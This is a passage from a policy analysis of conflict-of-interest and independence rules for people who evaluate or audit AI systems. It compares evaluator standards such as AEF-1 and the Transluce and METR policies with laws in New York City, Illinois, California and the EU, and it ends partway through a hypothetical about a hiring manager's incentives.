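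Disclosure might still discourage people from forming ties. David Rothman, a professor of social medicine at Columbia University, predicted that doctors might accept fewer payments once a federal database made them public, according to Milbank. The coin experiments could not detect any such benefit because their advisers had no choice about having a conflict.

### What is known about AI evaluators

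Nobody seems to have measured whether funding, shares or past employment affect what AI evaluators find. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* calls for research on how conflicts of interest affect AI evaluators' judgements. It proposes building on studies of auditing and professional judgement, including the 2006 paper on moral seduction.

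Such research would be harder than the FDA studies. A dozen or so members of a drug committee vote on the same question, so researchers can compare those with ties to those without. An AI evaluation usually produces one report from one organisation. If an evaluator with shares passes a model, the model may really be safe, and researchers may have no second verdict to compare with hers.

Researchers could instead adapt the auditor experiment by giving evaluators identical test results and telling half that the developer had hired them and half that a regulator had. They would need about 455 yes-or-no judgements from each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap as large as the auditors' (29 against 21 per cent). That is about 180 evaluators in total if each judged five cases, or more if each person's answers tended to be alike. It might be hard to find that many in such a small field,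 but government agencies and AI companies could pool their staff.

Until someone does this, rules for AI overseers have to rely on evidence from other fields. The most direct evidence comes from Pham-Kanter's study of votes, which supports rules about owning shares in the developer under review or sitting on its advisory board. The evidence that it matters who hires the overseer comes partly from experiments, which are better at showing cause, but the auditors' clients in them were imaginary. There is also field evidence, including a trial that changed who chose and paid pollution auditors.

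Research funding shows a similar pattern. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* found that all four reviews of artificial sweeteners funded by the sweetener industry reached favourable conclusions, and all four funded by its competitors reached unfavourable ones. Eight reviews are too few to settle much, but they suggest that a competitor's money can distort conclusions when it funds the research itself, even though the drug committee studies found no such effect from members' personal ties.

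The case against other ties rests mostly on analogy. An engineer who tests her own safety filter resembles the agents who could not stop favouring the side they had represented, though they had only argued for that side, whereas she built the filter. A former employee who spent years defending A's safety work may resemble them too, even after she sells her shares. None of these studies tested the effect of hoping for a future job or of being married to someone at the developer. Treating such ties as harmless for that reason would be unwise, because researchers have mostly studied the interests that people had to declare.

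People can also have ties through an organisation they represent. At the FDA meetings that Lurie and colleagues examined, patient groups disclosed an organisational conflict in 44 public testimonies. In 32 of these, they acknowledged money from a company whose products the meeting could affect. In *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, Kanter and Mankowitz (2026) note that the FDA has paid less attention to such ties among the patient and consumer representatives on its committees than to its scientists' conflicts. An AI safety panel could make the same mistake if it checked its engineers' shareholdings but did not ask who funded its public representatives.

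The evidence is thinnest for decisions like request (iii), in which the former employee helps write a testing standard for all developers. The studies by Lurie and colleagues and by Ackerley and colleagues covered votes on specific products and left out meetings on general questions. Yet 34 per cent of participants at general meetings had a conflict, compared with 23 per cent at product meetings. The transcripts gave no details for 60 per cent of the conflicts at general meetings, compared with 14 per cent at product meetings. The FDA classed the 2005 meeting on painkillers as a general one, and there the votes of people with ties would have decided whether two drugs stayed on the market.

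## Rules on personal ties for outside evaluators of AI companies

Organisations that evaluate AI models have begun to write conflict-of-interest rules for themselves without waiting for research on their own field. In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations, published *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*. The standard is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. Transluce, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, founded the Forum and chairs it, according to Transluce's *Governance* page.

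Transluce, METR and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio already use it. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, links to these early uses.

### What AEF-1 requires

Section 2.2 of AEF-1, as Bak-Coleman quotes it, requires that the system provider, meaning the developer whose system is being tested, "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". This role test applies to organisations but not to the people who work for them. Under it, a subsidiary of OpenAI could not present its test of an OpenAI model as independent, whatever it found. But control is a high threshold. A developer that supplied a third of an evaluator's income might influence it substantially without controlling it.

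According to Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy*, Section 2.3 requires evaluators to publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. Each evaluator can then decide which ties should disqualify its staff from an evaluation.

Section 2.4(3) requires the evaluator to clearly disclose potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation, including a competitor's shares in the evaluator. Section 2.4(5) has a question about staff who "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". These items resemble role tests because they depend on a job or a holding, but they require only disclosure. An evaluator that answered "Yes" to the employment question and explained why would apparently comply.

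| Clause | What it covers | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | Control of the evaluator by the system provider | Role test for the organisation |
| 2.3 | A published conflict-of-interest policy | Depends on what the evaluator writes |
| 2.4 | Potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation | Disclosure |
| 2.4(3) | A competitor's stake in the evaluator | Disclosure |
| 2.4(5) | Staff who also work for the provider or a direct competitor | Disclosure |

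None of these clauses is an effect test, because none requires anyone to estimate what an evaluator would gain or lose from a finding of "unsafe". Someone must still decide which conflicts are "relevant".

If the former employee of company A joined an evaluator that follows AEF-1, she would have to disclose her $400,000 of shares before judging A's new model. She could then evaluate it unless her employer's own policy prohibited it. Her answer to the employment question would not reveal her old job at A. If she helped write a testing standard, AEF-1 would not apply, because it covers only evaluations.

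The Forum's open letter, which appeared nine months after AEF-1, is stricter in some respects. It calls for embedded evaluators that no frontier AI company owns or governs and that have no other significant business with such companies, including the developer's rivals. It also says evaluators should not accept any payment or reward that depends on their findings. This is the closest the Forum comes to an effect test, because it rules out the most direct way a verdict could change an evaluator's income. But the letter is not binding, and its signatories signed in a personal capacity.

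### What Transluce and METR add

Unlike AEF-1, Transluce bars people from evaluating a developer's systems if they work for that developer or have a "significant financial interest" in it. The policy, last updated in November 2026, also counts interests held through a spouse, an equivalent partner or a dependent. It would clearly bar the former employee of company A from evaluating that company's systems, because $400,000 is significant by almost any standard.

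The case of a colleague with $5,000 of shares would be harder, because the policy gives no amount and someone at Transluce would have to decide. The policy defines "direct equity", which excludes diversified funds, but the recusal clause does not use the term. A drafter could make the clause more predictable by barring any direct equity in the developer under evaluation.

Transluce's policy is also weaker for managers. People who carry out or oversee an evaluation must report potential conflicts, but the guaranteed recusal covers only those who carry it out. Transluce could still recuse a manager with shares, or have someone else check her work, but the policy does not require it to. The SEC's rules for company auditors, by contrast, extend the ban on investments up the chain of command.

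METR uses a broader and less definite standard. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes METR's policy, which has staff write down the full details of any potential conflict and how the person contributed to the assessment, then consider whether a reasonable outsider who read all this would "have materially less trust in the assessment". This resembles the reasonable-investor standard for auditors. It can cover job talks, friendships and old consulting contracts without naming any of them. It also gives some weight to the person's role, so a conflict matters less for someone who kept the computers running than for someone who wrote the conclusions.

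Its weakness is that METR's staff have to imagine how an outsider would react to a colleague they know and probably trust. They would also have to redo the work if they decided the conflict was serious. Publishing the details would partly solve this, because real outsiders could then judge for themselves.

METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, although developers have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which companies measure model usage. Transluce allows paid evaluations if both sides disclose the payment, but it had not carried out any by November 2026.

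### Are there enough evaluators without shares?

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed barring only lead auditors from holding direct equity, because they worry that a complete ban on shares would leave too few auditors. Other team members would disclose their holdings, and recent employees of AI companies could do narrow technical work. The lead usually has the most discretion, so barring leads from holding equity removes much of the danger while excluding few people.

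Other fields have had conflict-of-interest rules for decades, and Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 could borrow from them. He notes that the medical journal editors' policy is about a page long, and that the journal *PNAS* counts interests from the 48 months before an author submits a paper. However, these are mostly disclosure rules, so an author who discloses a consulting contract can still publish. They show that AI evaluators could disclose much more with little difficulty, but not that the field could manage without everyone with ties to AI companies.

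Nobody seems to have published the figures that would settle the question, such as how many people are qualified to lead an evaluation and how many of them own shares in each developer. Evidence from US drug committees on the drawbacks of excluding people with conflicts of interest is mixed.

The size of the shortage depends heavily on what the ban covers. In an invented example, the field has 100 qualified evaluators and five developers. Seventy of the evaluators own shares in one developer each, 14 per developer. Each developer is due two audits, and each audit needs six people.

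- If nobody with shares in any developer may take part, 30 people are left, enough for five of the ten audits.
- If people are barred only from auditing the developer whose shares they own, 86 are available for each developer, and all ten audits can go ahead.
- If the bar applies only to leads, the field needs ten people who own no shares in the company they would lead on.

On these figures, a company-specific ban excludes far fewer evaluators than an industry-wide ban, even when it covers the whole team, because the 14 people who own A's shares can still audit B. That weakens the case for letting ordinary team members keep shares in the company under audit.

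The argument from scarcity is stronger for specialists. If only four people can test whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, and three of them used to work at company A and own its shares, a company-specific ban leaves one person to test A's model. Brundage and colleagues' rule would let the other three help under a lead who has no shares. A rule could limit this exception to skills that the evaluator has looked for elsewhere and failed to find, and require that each use be published.

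The scarcity of evaluators without shares can also ease after a company lists on the stock market, because former employees can then sell shares that were hard to sell before. Anthropic was planning to go public in November 2026, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Employees usually have to wait some months after a listing to sell, but an evaluator who kept her shares after that would be doing so by choice. A rule written for private companies could therefore be too lenient a year after a listing.

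New people can also enter the field. A funding plan published by Tech Policy Press argues for creating trusted third-party institutions before the first disaster, modeled on Germany's TÜV, the inspection bodies associated with steam boilers. Institutions that start early can train engineers who have never worked for a developer, while those that start after an accident will probably have to hire from the companies.

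### Recent jobs, old contracts and job talks

Joe Bak-Coleman, a researcher who has criticised the Forum in two blog posts, thinks AEF-1 misses many of the ties that matter most. After the first post, in November 2026, people involved in the project pointed him to AEF-1. He replied in December with a list of loopholes. The first is the word "simultaneously" in the employment question, which allows an evaluator who left a developer last week, or who will join it next week, to truthfully answer "No".

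Bak-Coleman gives three real cases. One is that of Tom Cunningham, who left OpenAI and joined METR, which credited him under "Evaluations and infrastructure" in its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026. The report evaluated OpenAI, but Bak-Coleman found no mention of Cunningham's recent job there in its AEF-1 checklist. His source for the move is a page from September 2025, about eight months before the report.

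Luke Hewitt consulted for OpenAI on the risk that AI could be used to persuade people, and is a listed contributor to the GPT-4o system card, OpenAI's account of that model's safety testing. He later co-wrote a Transluce report on how AI models, including GPT-4o, behave in conversations about mental health. This has an element of self-review, since he had helped to test the same model. But a harsh finding about mental health would not necessarily show that his earlier work on persuasion was bad, because the subjects are different. The justices in *Williams* disagreed over much the same point.

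From mid-August to late October 2026, METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, and it published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bak-Coleman, who cites the disclosures METR published with the assessment, one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist still recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.

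METR's defenders can fairly reply that the system worked, because readers learned about the talks even though AEF-1 had no question about them. A clause requiring only disclosure would have changed little here, except to put the information in the checklist. The clause would have to require recusal to change who did the work.

The talks are not evidence that the assessment was biased. It was unfavourable to Anthropic in some respects. In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models had been low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR also said that the company's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", as KSL reported. Six months earlier, METR (2026) had reviewed the same part of an earlier Anthropic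 report and found its evidence inadequate, although METR agreed with the conclusion on other grounds. METR also found that the company had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one.

These criticisms also do not prove that the talks had no effect, since nobody knows what the assessment would have concluded without that evaluator. An outsider would find this hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative. METR said much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Like the accounting cases in Moore and colleagues' experiment, this work has no definite answer, so a tie could influence the evaluator's judgment.

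An effect test would be awkward to apply here because it is unclear which finding Anthropic would have preferred. Its chief executive had called for the industry to slow down, so evidence that the company was speeding up might embarrass him. But the company was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors may welcome evidence that its models are improving twice as fast as a year earlier. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's co-founders, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. A rule that made evaluators stand aside while discussing a job with the company would apply regardless of which finding the company preferred.

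### Stakes held by rivals

AEF-1 bans only the developer under evaluation from controlling the evaluator. As Bak-Coleman observes, Anthropic and OpenAI could each control an organisation that evaluates the other without breaking section 2.2. Section 2.4(3) would require disclosure if the controlling company owned shares in the evaluator.

Bak-Coleman's real example is Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and in November 2026 OpenAI announced Goodfire as one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. They also do not show that Anthropic still owns the stake. If it does, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it.

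A harsh report on OpenAI might please Goodfire's investor, which competes with OpenAI, but it might also lose Goodfire further work at OpenAI. Money from a rival seemed to affect the artificial sweetener reviews, which it funded, but not the drug committee votes. A stake in the evaluator seems closer to research funding than to a committee member's consulting fee, though a small, passive investment is a weaker tie than either.

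The open letter's proposal that no frontier AI company should own or govern an embedded evaluator would rule out outright control by a rival. It is less clear whether a minority stake counts as ownership. A drafter could settle this with a threshold. For example, the rule could bar an evaluator from evaluating a developer's rivals if that developer has a seat on the evaluator's board or more than 5 per cent of its shares, and require only disclosure for smaller stakes.

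### Relatives and donors

Bak-Coleman uses an invented story to show several gaps at once. In it, a brother and sister found an AI company. The brother gives his shares to his sister, leaves, and starts an evaluation organisation funded by their father's charity. The father has also been asked to invest in the company. According to Bak-Coleman, no specific question in AEF-1's checklist would catch any of the resulting conflicts.

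That is a serious criticism of the checklist, but less so of the standard as a whole, because Section 2.4 also includes a general duty to disclose potential conflicts. It would be hard to argue in good faith that a sister's fortune is irrelevant. But an evaluator who wants to hide a tie, or who has honestly failed to think of it, can answer every specific question and consider the disclosure complete. Transluce's recusal clause would not settle the case either, because it covers spouses and dependents but not siblings.

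Relatives' positions are another gap. Transluce's clause covers a financial interest held through a spouse but does not clearly cover a spouse's position. Suppose an evaluator's husband took an unpaid seat on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Transluce's policy counts the foundation as an AI developer, but the evaluator herself would not work for it or have a financial interest in it. She should still report the tie as a potential conflict, and Transluce could then recuse her.

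Paul Christiano is married to a lead investigator of the Hugging Face break-in, and their case shows that timing matters too. METR said that he joined that board only after the investigation, so a rule about spouses' current posts would not have applied at the time. A rule about posts still under discussion might have applied, depending on when the discussions began, which is unclear from METR's reply.

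Bak-Coleman's first post is mainly about donors. He describes wealthy people who invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, with staff moving between the companies, charities and evaluators. He compares this to an oil industry whose shareholders pay for the organisations that inspect it. He says his argument is about this structure and the public's trust in it, regardless of what any individual did or intended. He built his map of these connections with extensive help from AI and asks readers to report mistakes.

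A personal tie is not always a conflict of interest. For example, Rajiv Dattani sits on METR's board and used to advise Transluce, which links two evaluators but doesn't link either to a developer. The tie would matter if someone cited METR's agreement with a Transluce report as an independent check. Page Hedley, who runs the organisation Guidelight, once advised OpenAI on policy and ethics. That is a tie to a developer, but how much it matters depends on how long ago he left and what he judges now.

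Funding is easier to assess because Transluce publishes figures. Transluce says that in 2025 it received 32 per cent of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6 per cent from those of OpenAI employees, all as unconditional donations. It received nothing from the companies themselves, and it refuses funding that would give a donor editorial control.

These safeguards prevent a donor from changing a report, but staff may still worry that a damaging finding about Anthropic will reduce next year's donations. If the donors' wealth is mostly in Anthropic's shares, a finding that lowered the company's value by 5 per cent might lower their donations by 5 per cent too, which would cost Transluce only 1.6 per cent of its revenue. If the donors were offended and stopped giving, Transluce would lose 20 times as much. Transluce's figures let readers take that possibility into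 account, and few other organisations that judge AI systems seem to publish anything comparable.

In these figures, a "developer employee" is someone who worked for the developer when they donated. This would exclude outside investors, as well as a founder who left Anthropic with a large shareholding and donated a month later. To include them, Transluce would have to ask its large donors what they own, and some might refuse.

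### What stricter clauses would cost

Most of the cases call for different clauses, and the clauses vary greatly in how many experts they would exclude.

| Case | Clause that would catch it | Who or what the field would lose |
|---|---|---|
| METR evaluator in job talks with Anthropic | Recusal from the start of talks until the evaluator turns the job down | One person for the rest of the assessment |
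| Cunningham's move from OpenAI to METR | One-year bar on evaluating a former employer | People who left that developer within the year |
| Hewitt's consulting for OpenAI | Four-year disclosure rule that includes consulting | Nobody, unless disclosure led to recusal |
| Anthropic's investment in Goodfire | Disclosure of any stake, and a bar above a set threshold | A whole organisation, if the stake is large enough |
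| Shares or posts held by close relatives | Disclosure for parents, siblings and partners, and recusal for large interests | Few people, but staff would lose some privacy |
| Donors with stakes in developers | Disclosure of large donors' holdings | Donors who value secrecy |

The clause on job talks seems to offer the most benefit for the burden it imposes. A team of five that lost one member halfway through an 11-week assessment would lose a tenth of its working time. The clause needs careful wording, because a developer could otherwise remove a critical evaluator by sending her an unexpected job offer. An evaluator who immediately declines and reports such an offer should be able to continue.

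A rule can set a shorter look-back period for recusal than for disclosure. A one-year bar would probably have covered Cunningham's move, but it might not have covered Hewitt's consulting. OpenAI published the GPT-4o system card in August 2024, and Transluce's report was an early use of a standard that did not exist until December 2025. If Hewitt's consulting ended when the system card came out, at least 16 months had passed by the time of the report. *PNAS*'s 48-month period would cover that gap. A four-year disclosure rule would require both men's ties to be disclosed without barring either man.

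A rule barring evaluators from judging their investors' rivals could reduce the number of available evaluators the most, because it excludes whole organisations instead of individuals. Suppose there were twelve evaluators, and each of the five developers had a large stake in a different one. If those five evaluators could not judge their investors or their investors' rivals, every developer would have to choose from the remaining seven. Exempting small stakes would exclude fewer evaluators, and requiring only disclosure would exclude none.

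Banning donations from developers' employees would also reduce the supply of experts, though less visibly. Such a ban would have cost Transluce 38 per cent of its 2025 revenue. If an organisation with 20 evaluators lost the same share and could not replace it, it could pay for about 12. Requiring disclosure would cost evaluators much less, at least until they found other funding.

The bars on shares and on recent jobs overlap, so combining them excludes fewer people than their separate totals suggest. In the invented field of 100 evaluators, 14 own shares in company A. Suppose that ten of the evaluators left jobs at A in the past four years, and that eight of them are among the 14. If a rule already bars the shareholders from evaluating A, adding a full four-year bar on A's former employees would exclude only two more people. A four-year bar on former employees of any developer could exclude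 50, if ten had also left each of the other four companies.

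## What AI laws require of auditors and of staff who supervise AI systems

The rules that outside evaluators write for themselves bind only the organisations that adopt them. New York City, Illinois, California and the European Union have laws that set conditions for AI auditors. These laws use role tests, disclosure and general standards of independence, but none contains an effect test. They have no conflict-of-interest rule for workers who supervise an AI system in daily use.

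### New York City's hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that scores, classifies or ranks people who apply for a job or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 48 per cent of men and 47 per cent of women, for example, the women's "impact ratio" is 47/48, or about 0.98.

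The statute calls for "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor" but does not define independence. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection did so in a rule it adopted in April 2023. Under the definition in the rules of the City of New York, an auditor must be capable of "objective and impartial judgment". An auditor is not independent if the auditor:

- "is or was involved in using, developing, or distributing" the tool;
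- has an employment relationship with the employer or the tool's vendor at any point during the audit;
- has "a direct financial interest or a material indirect financial interest" in either of them at any point during the audit.

All three are role tests. The first has no time limit, so an engineer who helped build a tool ten years ago can never audit it. The other two apply only during the audit. Someone who left the vendor last week and never worked on the tool can audit it. An auditor can also take a job with the vendor the day after finishing, and the rule does not mention job talks during the audit. The rule's distinction between direct and indirect interests matches the one used for company auditors.

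The employer is responsible for using an independent auditor. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool for 30 days could owe up to $44,000. The statute sets no separate penalty for an auditor who hides a shareholding.

### How the city has enforced the law

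The department began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, after a delay described in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York City Issues Final Rule on AI Bias Audit Law* (2023). The New York State Comptroller examined the first two years of enforcement and in December 2025 called the system "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department relied on complaints, but 75 per cent of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's 311 hotline never reached the department. The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set.

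None of the failings DLA Piper describes concerns an auditor's ties to an employer or vendor. That is weak evidence that auditors had no such ties, because the public, including rejected applicants who might complain, has little chance of spotting them. The statute requires employers to publish a summary of the audit's results and the date they began using the tool, but not the auditor's shareholdings or past work. Outsiders can easily check a role test only if someone publishes the facts it depends on.

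The department agreed to carry out most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, interviews and demonstrations of the tools. It could use the interviews to ask who conducted each audit and what ties they had.

### Illinois: a ban for the firm, disclosure for its staff

Illinois has the first law requiring independent audits of the developers of the most advanced AI models. California and New York State also regulate these developers, but only require them to describe how they use outside assessors, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, passed as SB 315, requires an independent audit every year from 2028. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations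 and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the Act's main section, which requires, among other things, that the developer follow its own published safety framework.

A developer may not hire an auditor if either of them "has a financial interest in the other party". This excludes an audit firm that owns shares in the developer and one in which the developer has invested. The Act does not define a financial interest or set a minimum. Read strictly, a single share would disqualify an auditor, as it does a federal judge. The Act also leaves unclear whether shares held through an index fund count.

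The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the results. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter proposes the same ban for embedded evaluators.

The Act treats an audit firm's staff more leniently than the firm itself. The ban on financial interests covers the "third party" that the developer hires. The audit report must list the people who did the audit, describe the firm's procedures for managing conflicts, and disclose "any conflicts of interest of any personnel involved in the audit". If the former employee of company A worked alone, her $400,000 of shares would clearly rule her out as A's auditor, but if she worked for an audit firm that owned no shares in A, the firm would apparently only have to disclose her shares. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a copy, with redactions for reasons such as trade secrets and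 public safety.

The Act contains no specific rule on former employees, self-review, other paid services or jobs after the audit. But it requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which could bring in some of the accounting profession's independence rules. A clear list in the Act would have been safer, because a developer could argue that those standards were written for financial statements.

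The Illinois Attorney General enforces the audit duty and can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one. As in New York City, the penalties apply to the company that hires the auditor, in this case the developer. That gives the developer a reason to ask about the auditor's finances, although it has less reason to investigate a tie that works in its favour.

### California's two laws

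California enacted two laws on AI auditors in September 2026. One of them, AB 1405, allows only auditors on a state register to offer or carry out a "covered AI audit" from 1 January 2029. A covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. This can include an audit that a company orders voluntarily to check whether it is obeying the law, which matters because California has no general requirement to have frontier models audited. An earlier draft covered only audits that a state statute required, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*.

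The enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) begins with a general standard. An auditor may not conduct an audit if it has a financial, business, employment or other interest "that would reasonably be expected to impair" its independence or objectivity. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count by itself. Three role tests follow:

- Auditors may not evaluate their own work, including any system or control that they materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
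- A person conducting an audit may not "seek, solicit, negotiate for, or accept employment" with the client while taking part in it.
- An auditor may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client in a job with material responsibility for the subject of the audit, or material participation in it.

If METR's assessment had been a covered audit, the clause on job talks would have applied to the evaluator who was discussing a job with Anthropic at the time. An auditor who turned down an unsolicited job offer could stay on the audit, because she would not have sought, negotiated for or accepted a job.

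California does not ban shareholdings outright. The former employee would almost certainly fail the general standard if she audited A on her own while owning $400,000 of its shares. The standard might also keep her from auditing A's rival B, because it covers interests in other companies that could impair her objectivity. But someone would have to decide whether her shares could reasonably be expected to do so. If she worked for a firm, lawyers could also dispute whether her personal shares counted as an interest of "the auditor", since other clauses refer separately to individuals.

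The law has no general ban on auditors selling other services to the clients they audit. A firm that built a client's safety controls could not audit them, but a firm that advised the client on an unrelated matter could, unless that relationship failed the general standard.

The rules on employment became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. A draft barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The enacted version drops the first rule and applies the second only to former employees whose work involved the subject of the audit. Narrowing the second rule keeps more experts available. For example, a former salesperson at A could help to audit its safety controls. Dropping the first rule is harder to justify, because an auditor who hopes to work for A can wait until the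 audit is over before asking for a job.

Licensed accountants follow their own profession's independence standards instead of these rules. The Government Operations Agency, which will keep the register, can add further standards and could use that power before 2029 to ban auditors from holding shares in a client. It can also investigate reports of misconduct, remove auditors from the register and refer them to the Attorney General. The law sets no fines of its own, and it does not require auditors to publish their interests or include them in the audit report. California has more rules about auditors' personal ties than Illinois but requires less disclosure. A legislature that combined California's rules with Illinois's disclosure requirements would let outsiders check whether auditors obeyed the rules.

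California's other law requires the same agency to publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations", expert bodies that assess the risks of AI systems, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Developers do not have to hire one. The agency must consider whether an organisation is free of "operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses. The organisation may accept payment at market rates, but not on terms that depend on the results.

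Another criterion is whether the organisation ensures that "financial relationships do not impact" its judgement. Taken literally, this would make the agency look into motives, which it would not have to do under a role test or an effect test. The agency would probably do better to turn this criterion into bans on specific shares and payments.

SB 813 requires each designated organisation to report every year on changes in its governance policies or funding that affect its independence. It also requires working groups on standards, whose members must include AI safety experts and "engineers from AI companies that are competitors". Serving on one of these groups is close to request (iii), to help write a testing standard. The law sets no specific conflict-of-interest rule for members. It appears to rely on rivals to check one another, which could work when a clause favours one company but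 not when a weak standard would suit them all.

### The EU's certifiers and scientific experts

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Some need approval from an outside certifier, known as a notified body. Article 31 requires a notified body to be independent of the company whose system it assesses, that company's competitors, and other businesses with an economic interest in the system. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in the "design, development, marketing or use" of high-risk systems. They must also avoid other work, particularly consultancy, that might conflict with their independent judgement.

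These rules mostly restrict the roles that certifiers and their staff may hold, backed by a general standard. They cover some ties that the American laws miss. For example, a body controlled by a rival of the developer would be very unlikely to pass, whereas the Illinois ban covers only ties to the developer under audit. But Article 31 does not specify which shares an individual assessor may own, so the certifier's own procedures have to set those limits.

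Few AI systems will go through a notified body. Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, developers of hiring tools check their own compliance, as do developers of most other systems on the Act's high-risk list. Notified bodies mainly deal with certain biometric systems and with products, such as medical devices, that may need outside certification anyway. New York City requires an outside audit of hiring tools, though its independence rules for auditors are fairly loose. The EU has stricter independence rules for certifiers but does not require outside certification of hiring tools.

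The Act also creates a panel of scientific experts to advise the European Commission's AI Office on general-purpose models and alert it to dangerous ones. Under Article 68, its members must be independent of every provider of AI systems or general-purpose models. This is an industry-wide role test, like the FDA's rule on its staff's shareholdings. It could exclude many people if the Commission read it literally, because a university that releases a model may be a provider. The Commission's implementing rules of March 2025, Regulation 2025/454, allow up to 60 experts.

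Each expert must make a public declaration of interests, and the AI Office must have procedures for preventing and managing conflicts. Article 92 applies the same conditions of independence to outside experts whom the Commission appoints to evaluate a model. The former employee of company A would probably have to sell her shares to qualify for either job, even if she never reviewed one of A's models.

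Developers of the most capable models can also sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Signatories agree to have independent external evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to their own testing. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. An evaluator is independent if it does not depend on the developer for money, operations or management and reaches its own conclusions. This definition applies to organisations and is close to the ban on developer control in AEF-1. It gives little guidance about an individual evaluator's shares or job prospects.

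| Rule | Whom it binds | Kind of rule | Start | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Employers | Role tests and a general standard | Enforced from July 2023 | City department |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Role test for the audit firm; disclosure for its staff | 2028 | Attorney General |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors | General standard and role tests | 2029 | Government Operations Agency |
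| California SB 813 | Designated verification organisations | Criteria on dependence; disclosure of funding changes | Criteria due by 2028 | Government Operations Agency |
| AI Act, Article 31 | Notified bodies | Role tests and a general standard | August 2025 | National authorities |
| AI Act, Article 68 | Panel experts | Industry-wide role test and disclosure | August 2025 | AI Office |
| Code of Practice | Developers that sign it | Role test for the evaluator | Voluntary | AI Office monitors commitments |

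### Workers who supervise a system in use

The AI Act is also the only one of these laws with detailed rules about workers who supervise a deployed system. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. Article 26(2) requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority", and to support those people.

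Neither article mentions conflicts of interest. An employer may pay a supervisor a bonus for speed, or appoint the person who bought the system to supervise it, without breaking any specific provision. Article 14 addresses one source of bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, and requires developers to help supervisors stay aware of it. That awareness would help little if a supervisor sees that a ranking is wrong but would lose money by correcting it.

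A worker could argue that Article 26(2) covers some conflicts indirectly. If her manager cuts her pay whenever she takes time to override the system, she has no real authority and her employer is hardly supporting her. An employer could reply that the article concerns qualifications and formal powers, and that lawmakers would have mentioned bonuses if they had wanted to regulate them. The worker's reading seems to fit the purpose of oversight better, but courts have not had to choose between the two.

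The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, which were originally due to begin in August 2026 and August 2027. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they now begin on 2 December 2027 for systems listed in the Act itself, including hiring tools, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, the Act usually requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check protects against one person's bias, but less so if both people earn a bonus for quick confirmations.

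New York City's law regulates the auditor of a hiring tool but does not address the interests of the manager who reads its scores. Yet how she uses those scores can determine whether the law applies. Under the city's rule, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. If a manager says that she gave the score and the interview equal weight, the employer may not need an audit. A manager who chose the tool, or who has to work through applications quickly, has a reason to understate how much she relied on it.

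### A hiring manager and the tool she chose

Suppose a hiring manager persuaded her company to buy a tool that ranks job applicants. She now reviews 300 of its rankings a month. Accepting a ranking takes her two minutes, while overriding one takes 12, because she has to read the application closely and write down her reasons. She earns a $500 bonus each month that she finishes the reviews within 20 hours.

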